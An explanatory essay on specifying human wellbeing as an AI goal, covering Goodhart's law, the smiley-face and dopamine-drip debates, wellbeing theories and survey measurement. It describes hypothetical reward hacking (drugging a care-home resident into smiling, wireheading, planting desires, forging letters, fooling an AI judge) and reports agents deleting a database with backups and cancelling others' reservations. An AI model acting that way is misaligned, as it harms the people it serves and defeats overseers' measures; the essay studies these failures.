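# Specifying safe, happy and uninfluenced human wellbeing as an AI goal

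## The goal and how it fails when taken literally

"Keep people safe and happy, without tampering with them" is a goal that a designer might give to an artificial intelligence (AI) system with power over how people live. The value specification problem is the task of stating such a goal so that a machine pursuing it produces the result the designer wanted. This goal looks modest because it leaves out most political disputes, and nearly everyone would accept it from a nurse. It is hard to specify mainly because an AI that can improve people's lives can often also change how those lives are measured, or change the people themselves, and either may be an easier way to get a high score.

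Each of the three demands in the sentence repairs a fault in a simpler goal. The oldest alternative is a list of rules, such as the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov drew up in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are always ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted machines to value human happiness instead, which is why the goal asks for people to be happy. It also asks for them to be safe because, as Hibbard warned, a machine maximising average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people score 8, 7 and 3 out of ten, the average is 6, and it rises to 7.5 when the third one dies.

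An AI could keep everyone safe and happy by holding them in a locked ward, alive, sedated and content, so the goal also requires that people be "uninfluenced". Influence here means any change that the AI's behaviour causes in a person's beliefs, feelings, standards or values, compared with some other course of events, such as one in which the AI did nothing. Read strictly, this requirement conflicts with making people happy, since cheering someone up changes their feelings. Much of the difficulty lies in defining influence so that the AI can cheer people up but can't sedate them and lock them in a ward.

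### Reward functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward function scores outcomes, and engineers train or build an AI to maximize the score. Ideally the function would score wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, though philosophers disagree about what that consists in. No instrument measures wellbeing directly, so the designer has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. If W is wellbeing, M is the measured proxy and E is the gap between them, then M = W + E. An AI that ranks its options by M gains as much from raising E as from raising W by the same amount.

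Suppose an AI assistant in a care home is rewarded for the number of hours a day that a camera detects a smile on a resident's face.

| Action | Effect on her wellbeing (W) | Hours of smiling (M) | Gap (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrange a visit from a friend | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Help to end a quarrel with her daughter | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Give a drug that locks her face in a smile | −8 | 24 | 32 |

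The proxy is perfect for the first three actions, and any trial limited to them would confirm this. An assistant without access to the drug helps to end the quarrel, as its designer hoped, but once it has access, the worst outcome gets the highest score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

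How hard the machine optimises also matters. An assistant that chose at random between the two top-scoring actions would give the drug half the time, while a strict maximiser would give it every time. Greater capability makes the problem worse because it adds rows to the table. Some of these will have a very large E, and a search for the highest M tends to find them.

### Smiling faces and the dopamine drip

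Hibbard's proposal involved more than the "train the AI on smiles" that people remember. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. He also included predictions of future happiness and measures such as health and wealth. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

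Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the goal, as would quintillions of microscopic mannequins with the right expressions. The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people. In a later book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces tiling the galaxy, and this became the better-known version.

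Hibbard (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that any intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that the model would come to equate happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby starts out valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and learning connects those simple values to a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard (2006) gave a shorter and better-known answer in *Reply to AIRisk*, pointing out that Yudkowsky's AI has to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

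Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied with two arguments, one of which has held up better than the other. The first is about learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile" is 2 raised to that number. No feasible set of labelled photographs can rule out all but one of these ways. If the training set marks three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits the labels as well as one that excludes them. Which rule the AI learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army neural network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, though he never traced the story to a source and allows that it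 may not be true.

The other argument assumes that the detector agrees with Hibbard about every face. A sufficiently powerful AI would still do best by wiring real faces into permanent smiles and then making more of them. This outcome, the bottom row of the table, involves no misclassification. Hibbard's 2006 answer is about recognition accuracy, so it does not address this problem. His 2003 answer does, but only if a machine's values grow along with its knowledge, as a child's do. If the machine's reward stays tied to expressions, a better model of the world may only make it better at predicting what produces them. Hibbard later amended the scheme so that human agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the AI could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes.

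Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer whose goal was to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI described a variant in which the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014) quotes both examples in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* to refute them.

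The drip is a harder case than the smileys. The people on it are real and, if the drug works as the story assumes, they feel pleasure. Someone who holds that wellbeing consists in pleasure needs a further reason to call this a failure. Most people react by amending the goal. Yudkowsky's short note *Happiness maximizer* lists the usual amendments, from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to "do what I mean". With each amendment, it becomes less plausible that we could "just tell it to make people happy".

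### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, thought the whole family of scenarios incoherent. An AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its abstract terms are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it cuts long searches short for lack of time. When its programmers protest that the drip conflicts with everything they intended and must result from a design error, the scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care". To do so, Loosemore argues, it must treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he expects that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

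Loosemore also suggested "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and thought it a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. He accuses Yudkowsky of tacitly assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, when a designer could easily rank it lower.

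Loosemore's critics answer that he confuses two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and badly specified goals. A machine that knows it is fallible has reason to doubt its beliefs. But it may be right that the drip yields the highest score, and also right that the programmers wanted something else. Neither belief gives it a motive to change course unless its reward function already gives weight to what the programmers wanted. People at MIRI summarize this as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, takes the slogan to mean that the machine cares a great deal about the function it has and not at all about the intention behind it. He also quotes a comparison from MIRI's research agenda, that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not come to abhor contraceptives.

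The critics are right that a machine can, without contradiction, understand a wish and not have it as a goal. Loosemore is also right that the bad design isn't inevitable, since a designer can try to build in a check that makes the machine ask its programmers before acting. But the check protects people only if the programmers are still thinking for themselves when they answer, so it has to cover whatever the machine tells them beforehand, including how it describes its plan. His remedy therefore depends on a working definition of "uninfluenced".

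### What current language models change

For most of this dispute, no machine understood the instruction. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text, now do. If asked whether a drip of pleasure drugs is what people mean by a happy life, one will say no and explain why. Barnett, writing about OpenAI's GPT-4, separates three things that people in the older debate tended to blur together: an AI understanding what people value, people having a function they can consult to find out which outcomes are good, and an AI acting to bring those outcomes about. He argues that GPT-4, at least in text, came close to an average person's judgement of which outcomes are good, and that MIRI's writers had expected this to be hard. He does not claim that GPT-4 acted to bring those outcomes about.

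That correction seems fair, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument from examples, because nobody now has to convey "happiness" through a few labelled photographs. Loosemore also deserves some credit, because language models look more like the systems he favoured, in which many weak constraints act at once, than like the rigid logical reasoner he criticised.

In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe two agents whose behaviour went wrong. One ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups. The other got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that AI does not yet grasp the unstated context of a request, but these incidents alone do not establish that. As Loosemore's critics pointed out, there is a difference between missing an unspoken rule and being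 able to state it but acting without regard to it, and the agent that cancelled the reservations may have done either.

"Keep people happy" is a vague instruction, and there is also some evidence that agents often act on vague instructions without knowing what the user intended. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions for running and deploying software, varying how much information they had about the user's intent. They acted in 72.3% of runs when this information was complete and in 58.5% when it was missing. They were almost as likely to act when the operation was broad or irreversible (64.0%) as when it was contained (65.5%). Overall rates ranged from about 48% to 83% across systems, so designers can at least partly change the tendency to guess.

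Better understanding also doesn't solve the measurement problem. Suppose engineers use a language model as the judge and reward another AI whenever the judge rates people as doing well. The judge relies on transcripts, camera images and people's own answers. The AI being trained can affect all of these, as well as the people who give the answers. In this case, M is the judge's verdict and E is whatever fools the judge. Companies already run a mild version of this when they train chatbots on users' ratings.

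Training may also fail to instil the rewarded goal at all. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the worry that training leaves a system with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that these drives lead to disaster once the system is more powerful or in unfamiliar circumstances. The essay takes this concern seriously but gives it less weight than Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability.

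### The order of the steps

Anyone writing the goal down has to define "happy" first, because a measurement can only be judged against what it is meant to measure. They then need a source of data. They can ask people how they are, collect people's ratings of the AI's answers, or look for signs of happiness in the brain, but the AI can distort each of these in a different way. Next they have to define "safe", which raises the questions of how much happiness or freedom a person may trade for protection and who decides.

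Specifying "uninfluenced" takes several steps. The designer has to stop the AI from steering the process by which it learns what people want. When a person has changed, she has to choose between the earlier self's judgment and the later self's. Because an AI that talks to people will always affect them, she also has to separate influence they could reasonably object to from ordinary help, information and company. She can then test the target on real users for long enough to see whether their scores track how well their lives are going.

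## Deciding what "happy" means

The word "happy" can describe a mood that lasts an afternoon, contentment with one's circumstances, or a whole life that has gone well. A designer has to choose among these, because an AI that maximises one may do little for the others. Philosophers usually approach the choice through the idea of wellbeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes from moral goodness. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good without being good for the giver.

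Most theories of wellbeing belong to one of three families. Hedonists identify wellbeing with pleasure, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective list theorists with a set of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Many social scientists instead use life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going.

Training a model on people's ratings still requires choosing a theory of happiness. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook chapter, describes a model of this kind that scores written scenarios. It gives −4.6 to diverting a runaway train so that it hits one person, −7.9 to letting it hit three, and −6 to touching a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. The people who supplied the training data were rating how pleasant each scenario would be, so whoever wrote their instructions had already chosen a theory.

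### Pleasure

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Nearly everyone thinks pleasure is good for them, and it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Hedonism also suits engineers because it gives them a single quantity to add up. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. In the simplest version, you find the value of a life by multiplying the intensity of each experience by its duration, counting pains as negative, and adding up the results.

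Adding up pleasure this way can rank an oyster's life above a human's. Suppose a rich human life yields 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, while a barely conscious oyster gets one unit a year. The human total is 80,000, so an oyster that lives longer than 80,000 years has the better life. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures also differ in quality, and that no amount of animal pleasure is worth as much as the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His critics answer that if something other than pleasantness makes Shakespeare better, Mill has given up hedonism.

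An AI maximising Bentham's sum would look for whatever produces the most pleasure from the fewest resources, which is probably not reading Shakespeare. The most direct method is wireheading, which originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through an electrode and now also covers drugs. A seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each, and a wireheading AI could raise the pleasure in every one without changing anything else about the person's life. This is the same case as the dopamine drip, and a strict hedonist has to count it as a success.

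### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against that conclusion in 1974 and revised it in 1989. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the 1989 version, in which you enter for life and forget having done so. The machine works perfectly, and other people can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument runs as follows.

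1. If only the way experiences feel can affect wellbeing, a person who would have more pleasure in the machine would be better off there.
2. The machine would give most people more pleasure than their present lives.
3. Most people nevertheless judge that they should stay out, even for their own sake.
4. The best explanation is that something besides experience, such as contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
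5. Hedonism is therefore false, along with every other theory on which only mental states matter.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The fact that most people value something does not prove that it is valuable, so the argument works only if there is no better explanation of why people refuse.

Hedonists have proposed several replies. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality, so even the refusal has a hedonistic source. This requires that everyone who refuses is pursuing pleasure without knowing it, which is hard to establish. A better-supported reply is that people don't respond to the story as Nozick wrote it. Dan Weijers found that about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*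 (Weijers 2013) attributes this to intuition, which quickly matches a new situation to remembered ones. Those memories contain details, such as unreliable machines, that the story leaves out. Because the matching is unconscious, people can't tell by introspection what caused their reaction.

People might also refuse Nozick's machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted a free swap, although around half had presumably received the item they liked less. Reality is the status quo in Nozick's story, so people who refuse might value reality itself or just what is familiar. Reversing the story, so that life in the machine is the status quo, would help test which explanation is right.

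### Testing the reversed story

Felipe De Brigard ran this test as a graduate student and published it in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his story, a stranger comes to your door and tells you that your brain has been attached to an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologises and offers to disconnect you. De Brigard gave this story to three groups of 24 students. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and the last that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

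In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. His students advised a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland repeated the Boris story but made the two lives equally pleasant.

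| Choice | Researcher | Chose real life |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in your present life or enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 84% |
| Leave the machine, knowing nothing about your real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Advise Boris, when the machine is more pleasant | Weijers | about 45% |
| Advise Boris, when both lives are equally pleasant | Rowland | 90% |

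The Monaco result is the most surprising because half the students stayed, even though leaving would have brought contact with reality and presumably more pleasure. A preference for the familiar explains this better than a love of either reality or pleasure. However, the groups were small. The gap between 54% and 50% is one student, and the 50% result, from a group of 24, has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

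Leaving De Brigard's machine also means losing everyone you know. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested how much this matters. Of 140 American adults offered a place in a machine, 58% thought they should refuse. That share fell to 32% in a separate group of 101 who learned that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. Some of what looks like attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to particular people. This gives hedonism little support, because the machine offered improved copies of those people, and on a hedonist view a perfect copy of a friend is as good as the friend.

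Rowland's result is the strongest evidence that reality has some value. Hedonists object that he offered no "makes no difference" option, but only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in their written explanation that it made no difference. Their better objection is what philosophers call the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life when it is just as pleasant, in case hedonism is false. De Brigard (2025) still argues against valuing reality in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to his explanation and pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

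The most plausible reading is Rowland's, that many people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. This should worry anyone designing a reward function, because if contact with reality has a fixed weight, an AI that can keep increasing pleasure will eventually outweigh it. In the prison version, 87% of those who believed they were already in the machine chose to stay, so an AI that connected people first and asked them afterwards might get far more approval than one that asked first.

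### Satisfied desires

People who refuse the machine mostly say that they want to do things in the real world, not just seem to do them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes that this answer suggests a different theory, on which a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) sets out the standard form. A desire is fulfilled if what she wants actually happens, whether or not she feels satisfied, and stronger desires count for more.

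The best argument for desire theory is that benefits have to connect with what a person cares about. It is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since almost everyone wants them. But the theory protects people from the experience machine only if they don't want to plug in, and it implies that anyone who does want to is better off inside.

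An AI maximising satisfied desires would often find it easier to change people's desires than to change the world. If wellbeing is the sum of separate satisfactions, the AI could give people an intense wish for the sun to rise every morning, which would then be satisfied daily. If wellbeing instead depends on having the whole life one most wants, the AI could teach people to want whichever life is easiest to provide. The simple theory allows both, because a planted desire counts as much as any other.

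Philosophers have worried more about ignorance than about planted desires. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual fix is to count only what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. James Griffin objected that his fully informed self might love caviar, but serving it to his actual self, whose palate is untrained, would not benefit him. Other philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want for the actual self. But the informed self might feel only contempt for someone so ignorant. Stipulating that the informed self wants what is good for the actual self makes the definition circular, because what is good for her is what the definition is supposed to explain.

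Heathwood suggests leaving desires as they are. Eating the pie is good in itself for someone who wants it, but the illness frustrates so many of his other desires that eating it is bad for him overall. An AI could apply this by forecasting how each action would affect a person's other desires, without simulating an adviser. But it would still have a reason to plant easily satisfied desires in people.

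John Rawls gave a harder case, a gifted person whose main aim is to count blades of grass in park squares. He might keep this aim even if he were better informed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response, which is to count only desires that someone forms with a proper appreciation of their object. But then the value of the object mostly determines what is good for the person, and the theory is nearly an objective list theory.

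### Lists of goods

An objective good benefits a person whether or not she wants or enjoys it. Typical lists include friendship, achievement, knowledge and beauty, usually alongside happiness. The psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed a list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Such lists explain what is missing from the life of the grass-counter and from life in the machine. They also remove an AI's incentive to plant desires that are easy to satisfy, since doing so doesn't give anyone a friend or teach them anything.

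An AI maximising the items on a list would have to decide how much of one was worth how much of another, and would tend to produce whichever item raised its score most for the least effort. It might also force the goods on people, for example by enrolling a contented recluse in compulsory social events. This is a practical form of the standard objection to lists, that a life could score highly on every item and still leave the person living it miserable or indifferent. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, also denied that a list could be a theory of wellbeing. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects that objection and argues that a list can make room for many different kinds of good life.

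Adding autonomy, the freedom to shape one's own life, to the list of goods would give the AI a reason to leave the recluse alone. The AI Safety Book raises a difficulty. If nothing can improve a life unless the person freely accepts it and it makes her happier, the other goods may be redundant. If autonomy is instead one good among several, the AI can override it whenever the others together outweigh it.

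### Life satisfaction and authentic happiness

If wellbeing means life satisfaction, nobody else has to list what makes a person's life good. She judges her life herself, weighing her pleasures, projects and relationships by her own priorities. An AI maximising her satisfaction might improve her life, but it could also hide bad news from her or persuade her to expect less. The standard objection is that people's satisfaction depends on their standards, which can be low for bad reasons. The philosopher L. W. Sumner describes a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who report that they are satisfied. He suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards.

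Sumner's solution is to keep the person's verdict but set conditions on when it counts. He defines wellbeing as authentic happiness, which is informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) reconstructs the two conditions. Under the information requirement, a person's happiness in the parts of life that matter to her must not rest on false beliefs. She knows enough when no further information would change her verdict. Under the autonomy requirement, her happiness must not result from coercion, indoctrination, exploitation or anything similar.

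The information requirement deals with the case of the deceived businessman. At the end of his life, he believes that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children and neighbours feign love and respect for personal gain, and his partner has been stealing from the firm. A hedonist would say his life went very well. Sumner asks what the man would conclude if he learned the truth. He might decide that his life had been a farce or that it was great anyway, and Sumner accepts either answer.

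The autonomy requirement covers a different kind of interference. Suppose the AI in the care home forges a weekly letter from a resident's daughter, and the resident rates her life at nine out of ten. If she would lower her rating to three on learning of the forgery, the nine doesn't count. Now suppose the AI forges no letters and instead spends a year coaxing her into the view that families are overrated. She rates her life at eight, and would stand by that rating if she knew every fact about her daughter. Only the autonomy requirement gives a reason to reject the eight. For a designer who follows Sumner, "uninfluenced" is therefore already part of what "happy" means.

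This would be an advance, since an AI would gain nothing from happiness it had produced by deceit or indoctrination. But Petersen's objections show several ways around it. In one example, a man points a toy gun at your head and counts to ten. Your terror rests on a false belief, so by Sumner's conditions it does not count against your wellbeing at the time. An AI built on this rule could frighten people with invented dangers without lowering its score. The designer would need to discount inauthentic happiness but still count all suffering.

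Petersen also asks you to choose between visiting two dying acquaintances. One would be delighted, but only because he wrongly thinks you like him. The other knows you don't and would enjoy the visit slightly. If wellbeing is all that matters, as Sumner believes, only the second man's small pleasure counts, and Petersen finds that implausible. Giving inauthentic happiness partial weight would avoid this result, but it would again give an AI a reason to deceive people. If inauthentic happiness counts for a tenth as much as authentic happiness, an AI that can produce twenty times more of it by lying will lie.

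Sumner's two requirements apply only to those capable of meeting them, because he wants his account of wellbeing to cover infants and animals, for whom enjoyment is enough. An AI could therefore avoid both requirements by sedating someone until she could no longer assess her life. To prevent this, the designer has to judge a person by the capacities she had before the AI acted.

### Is the account circular?

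Outside influences shape everyone's standards. A child whose parents teach her to value hard work doesn't choose that value any more than another child chooses to expect little from life. Sumner needs to explain why the first child is autonomous and the second may not be. As Petersen notes, Sumner doesn't say which account of autonomy is correct, and trusts that the implications for wellbeing will be clear once someone has worked one out.

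It would be circular to say that shaping undermines autonomy when it leaves the person worse off, because the theory is meant to define "worse off". Sumner could hardly accept this, since he makes the same complaint about his opponents. According to Badhwar's *Happiness*, he argues that it is circular to explain wellbeing by requiring that a life be truly good for the person who lives it. Badhwar thinks this argument fails and that objective standards remain possible.

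Another approach is to tell the person how she acquired her standards and ask whether she accepts them. This isn't circular, but she has to answer using the standards in question, so the most thorough indoctrination would pass most easily. The care-home AI could even train residents not to mind having been deceived, and both of Sumner's requirements would then appear to be met. *Authentic Happiness (2010)* argues that his conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism, which would do harm in a case like this.

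The remaining option is to define autonomy without mentioning wellbeing, by ruling out certain ways of shaping the standards, such as lies, threats and isolation. This avoids the circularity, but the list of forbidden processes has to be complete, and an AI may find one that isn't on it, such as choosing which true facts to mention.

So Sumner's account is unfinished rather than circular, and it lacks the definition of "uninfluenced" that the designer needed. An AI designer's task is easier than Sumner's in one respect, because she can rule out improper influence by the AI without first settling which parts of an ordinary upbringing were legitimate. But if she then takes everyone's existing standards as given, the AI has little reason to help the beggar who has learned to expect nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences.

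### Steering that nobody notices

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky argues that influence can matter even when it doesn't change anyone's experience. He begins with futurist Greg Stock's prediction that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery with something more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would make sure never to take them.

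A common reply to Yudkowsky is that he must expect refusing to make him happier. He answers that an act can have an effect without being done for the sake of that effect alone. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing, he feels less pain, but he may also have taken it so that he could finish the piece. Someone who wants to reduce all value to happiness would have to show that happiness is the only consequence people care about, not just one that is usually present. Yudkowsky doesn't value objects by themselves either, and sees no worth in a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks a discovery has its full value only when it is real and someone is there to enjoy it.

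He would refuse to enter a perfect simulation even if he could take a pill to forget doing so, which means he isn't just objecting to the discomfort of knowing he was in one. He also cares whether people reached their situation through their own efforts. If a hidden "puppet master" had arranged everything, he would think less of the outcome, even if it were otherwise identical and nobody ever found out. He adds that this becomes an important ethical issue once some agents are powerful enough to adjust people's futures without their knowledge.

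As evidence about wellbeing, this has the same weakness as Nozick's argument, because reluctance to take the pill could also come from status quo bias. Yudkowsky is also describing what he values in the future as a whole, so a hedonist could agree that secret steering is wrong and still hold that the people steered are no worse off. This disagreement affects how the goal is designed. If hidden steering lowers wellbeing, it belongs in the wellbeing score, where enough pleasure might outweigh it. If it is wrong for some other reason, the designer may prefer a separate rule that no amount of pleasure can override.

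No questionnaire or brain scan could distinguish two lives that feel exactly the same. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's view therefore has to examine what the AI did as well as how people ended up. The other theories need different evidence, and under each, an AI could tamper with something different.

| Theory | What someone would have to measure | What an AI could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The intensity and duration of pleasure and pain | The brain, through drugs or electrodes, or the signal that stands in for pleasure |
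| Life satisfaction | The person's overall verdict on her life | Her answer, her beliefs about her life or her standards |
| Satisfied desires | What she wants, how strongly, and whether it happens | Her desires, by planting ones that are easy to satisfy |
| Informed desires | What she would want if she knew all the relevant facts | The choice of facts, or the model that predicts her informed wishes |
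| Objective list | How much of each good she has, and its weight | The goods themselves, by supplying counterfeits such as staged friendships |
| Authentic happiness | Her verdict, and whether it is informed and autonomous | Her capacity to judge, her concern for the truth or the test of autonomy |

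## Measuring happiness by asking people

The simplest way to find out how happy people are is to ask them. Their answers about how they feel or how satisfied they are, called self-reports, measure wellbeing most directly if hedonism or a life satisfaction theory is correct. Self-reports are weaker evidence about the goods on an objective list, since people can be wrong about whether they have them. Nearly everything known about the accuracy of self-reports comes from surveys in which the people asking gained nothing from a high score.

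### What the questions ask

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, advises statistics offices on how to ask people about their wellbeing. By 2023, close to 90% of its members collected data on life satisfaction, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends three questions that together take about a minute. They ask how satisfied people are with life as a whole "these days", how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. People answer each on a scale from 0 to 10. For surveys with room for only one question, the OECD recommends the one about satisfaction.

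The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder whose top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Each person therefore decides what the ends of the scale mean, and someone who can't imagine much may have a fairly modest life in mind for the top step.

Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The total runs from 5 to 35. In *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older*, a total of 5 to 9 means extreme dissatisfaction and 31 to 35 means extreme satisfaction.

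Other methods measure momentary affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a given time. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. This relies very little on memory, but it is expensive and interrupts people. In the day reconstruction method, which is cheaper, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or walking the dog, and rate their feelings in each.

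Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, turned such diaries into a single score called net affect, which is about as close as survey researchers come to Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains. They averaged the ratings for happy, affectionate and calm, subtracted the average for tense, depressed and angry, and weighted each episode by its length. A person who spends three hours at +4 and one hour at −2 has a net affect of (12 − 2) / 4 = 2.5.

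Krueger and Schkade found that life satisfaction rises with income much more strongly than net affect does. An AI scored on life satisfaction would therefore have more reason to raise people's incomes than an AI scored on net affect.

### How repeatable the answers are

Suppose a person's answer is her true level plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that is real:

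reliability = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of errors)

Researchers estimate random error by asking the same people twice, close enough together that their lives have probably not changed much, and correlating the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean no random error. Krueger and Schkade did this with 229 working women in Texas, who filled in diaries about two Wednesdays a fortnight apart and also rated their lives as a whole. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018), a review, includes a test with a gap of only an hour. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, 4,999 people completed the Satisfaction with Life Scale twice.

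| Measure | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single life satisfaction question | One hour | 0.62 |
| Single life satisfaction question | Two weeks | 0.59 |
| Net affect from day reconstruction | Two weeks | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale, five studies | Two to ten weeks | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Six years | 0.66 |
| Household income | Two weeks | 0.96 |

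The five-item scale often measures satisfaction better than a single question because errors in the items partly cancel out. In the six-year study, the average score was 27.0 both times, so rises in some people's scores must have offset falls in others'. People whose satisfaction rose also tended to report better mental health and less anxiety, so the changes weren't all noise.

A reliability of 0.6 is poor for judging one person but good enough for comparing large groups. If answers on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the random error in one person's answer is typically about 1.3 points. In the average of 1,000 people's answers, it shrinks to about 0.04 points. This is one reason the OECD wants samples of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000.

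### What the answers predict

People could answer consistently and still be wrong. Researchers can't observe feelings directly, so they check whether the answers agree with other evidence. Lucas cites an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by others who know them. The correlation is moderate, perhaps partly because friends and relatives don't see everything a person feels.

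People's later behaviour is a better check, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for up to 34 years. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts that included income, education, employment and marital status.

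The advantage was sometimes tiny, and neither kind of model predicted individuals well. For job changes in Britain, the model with satisfaction explained 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the model with the other facts. But it would be hard to get even this much predictive power from meaningless numbers. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* also mentions a study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

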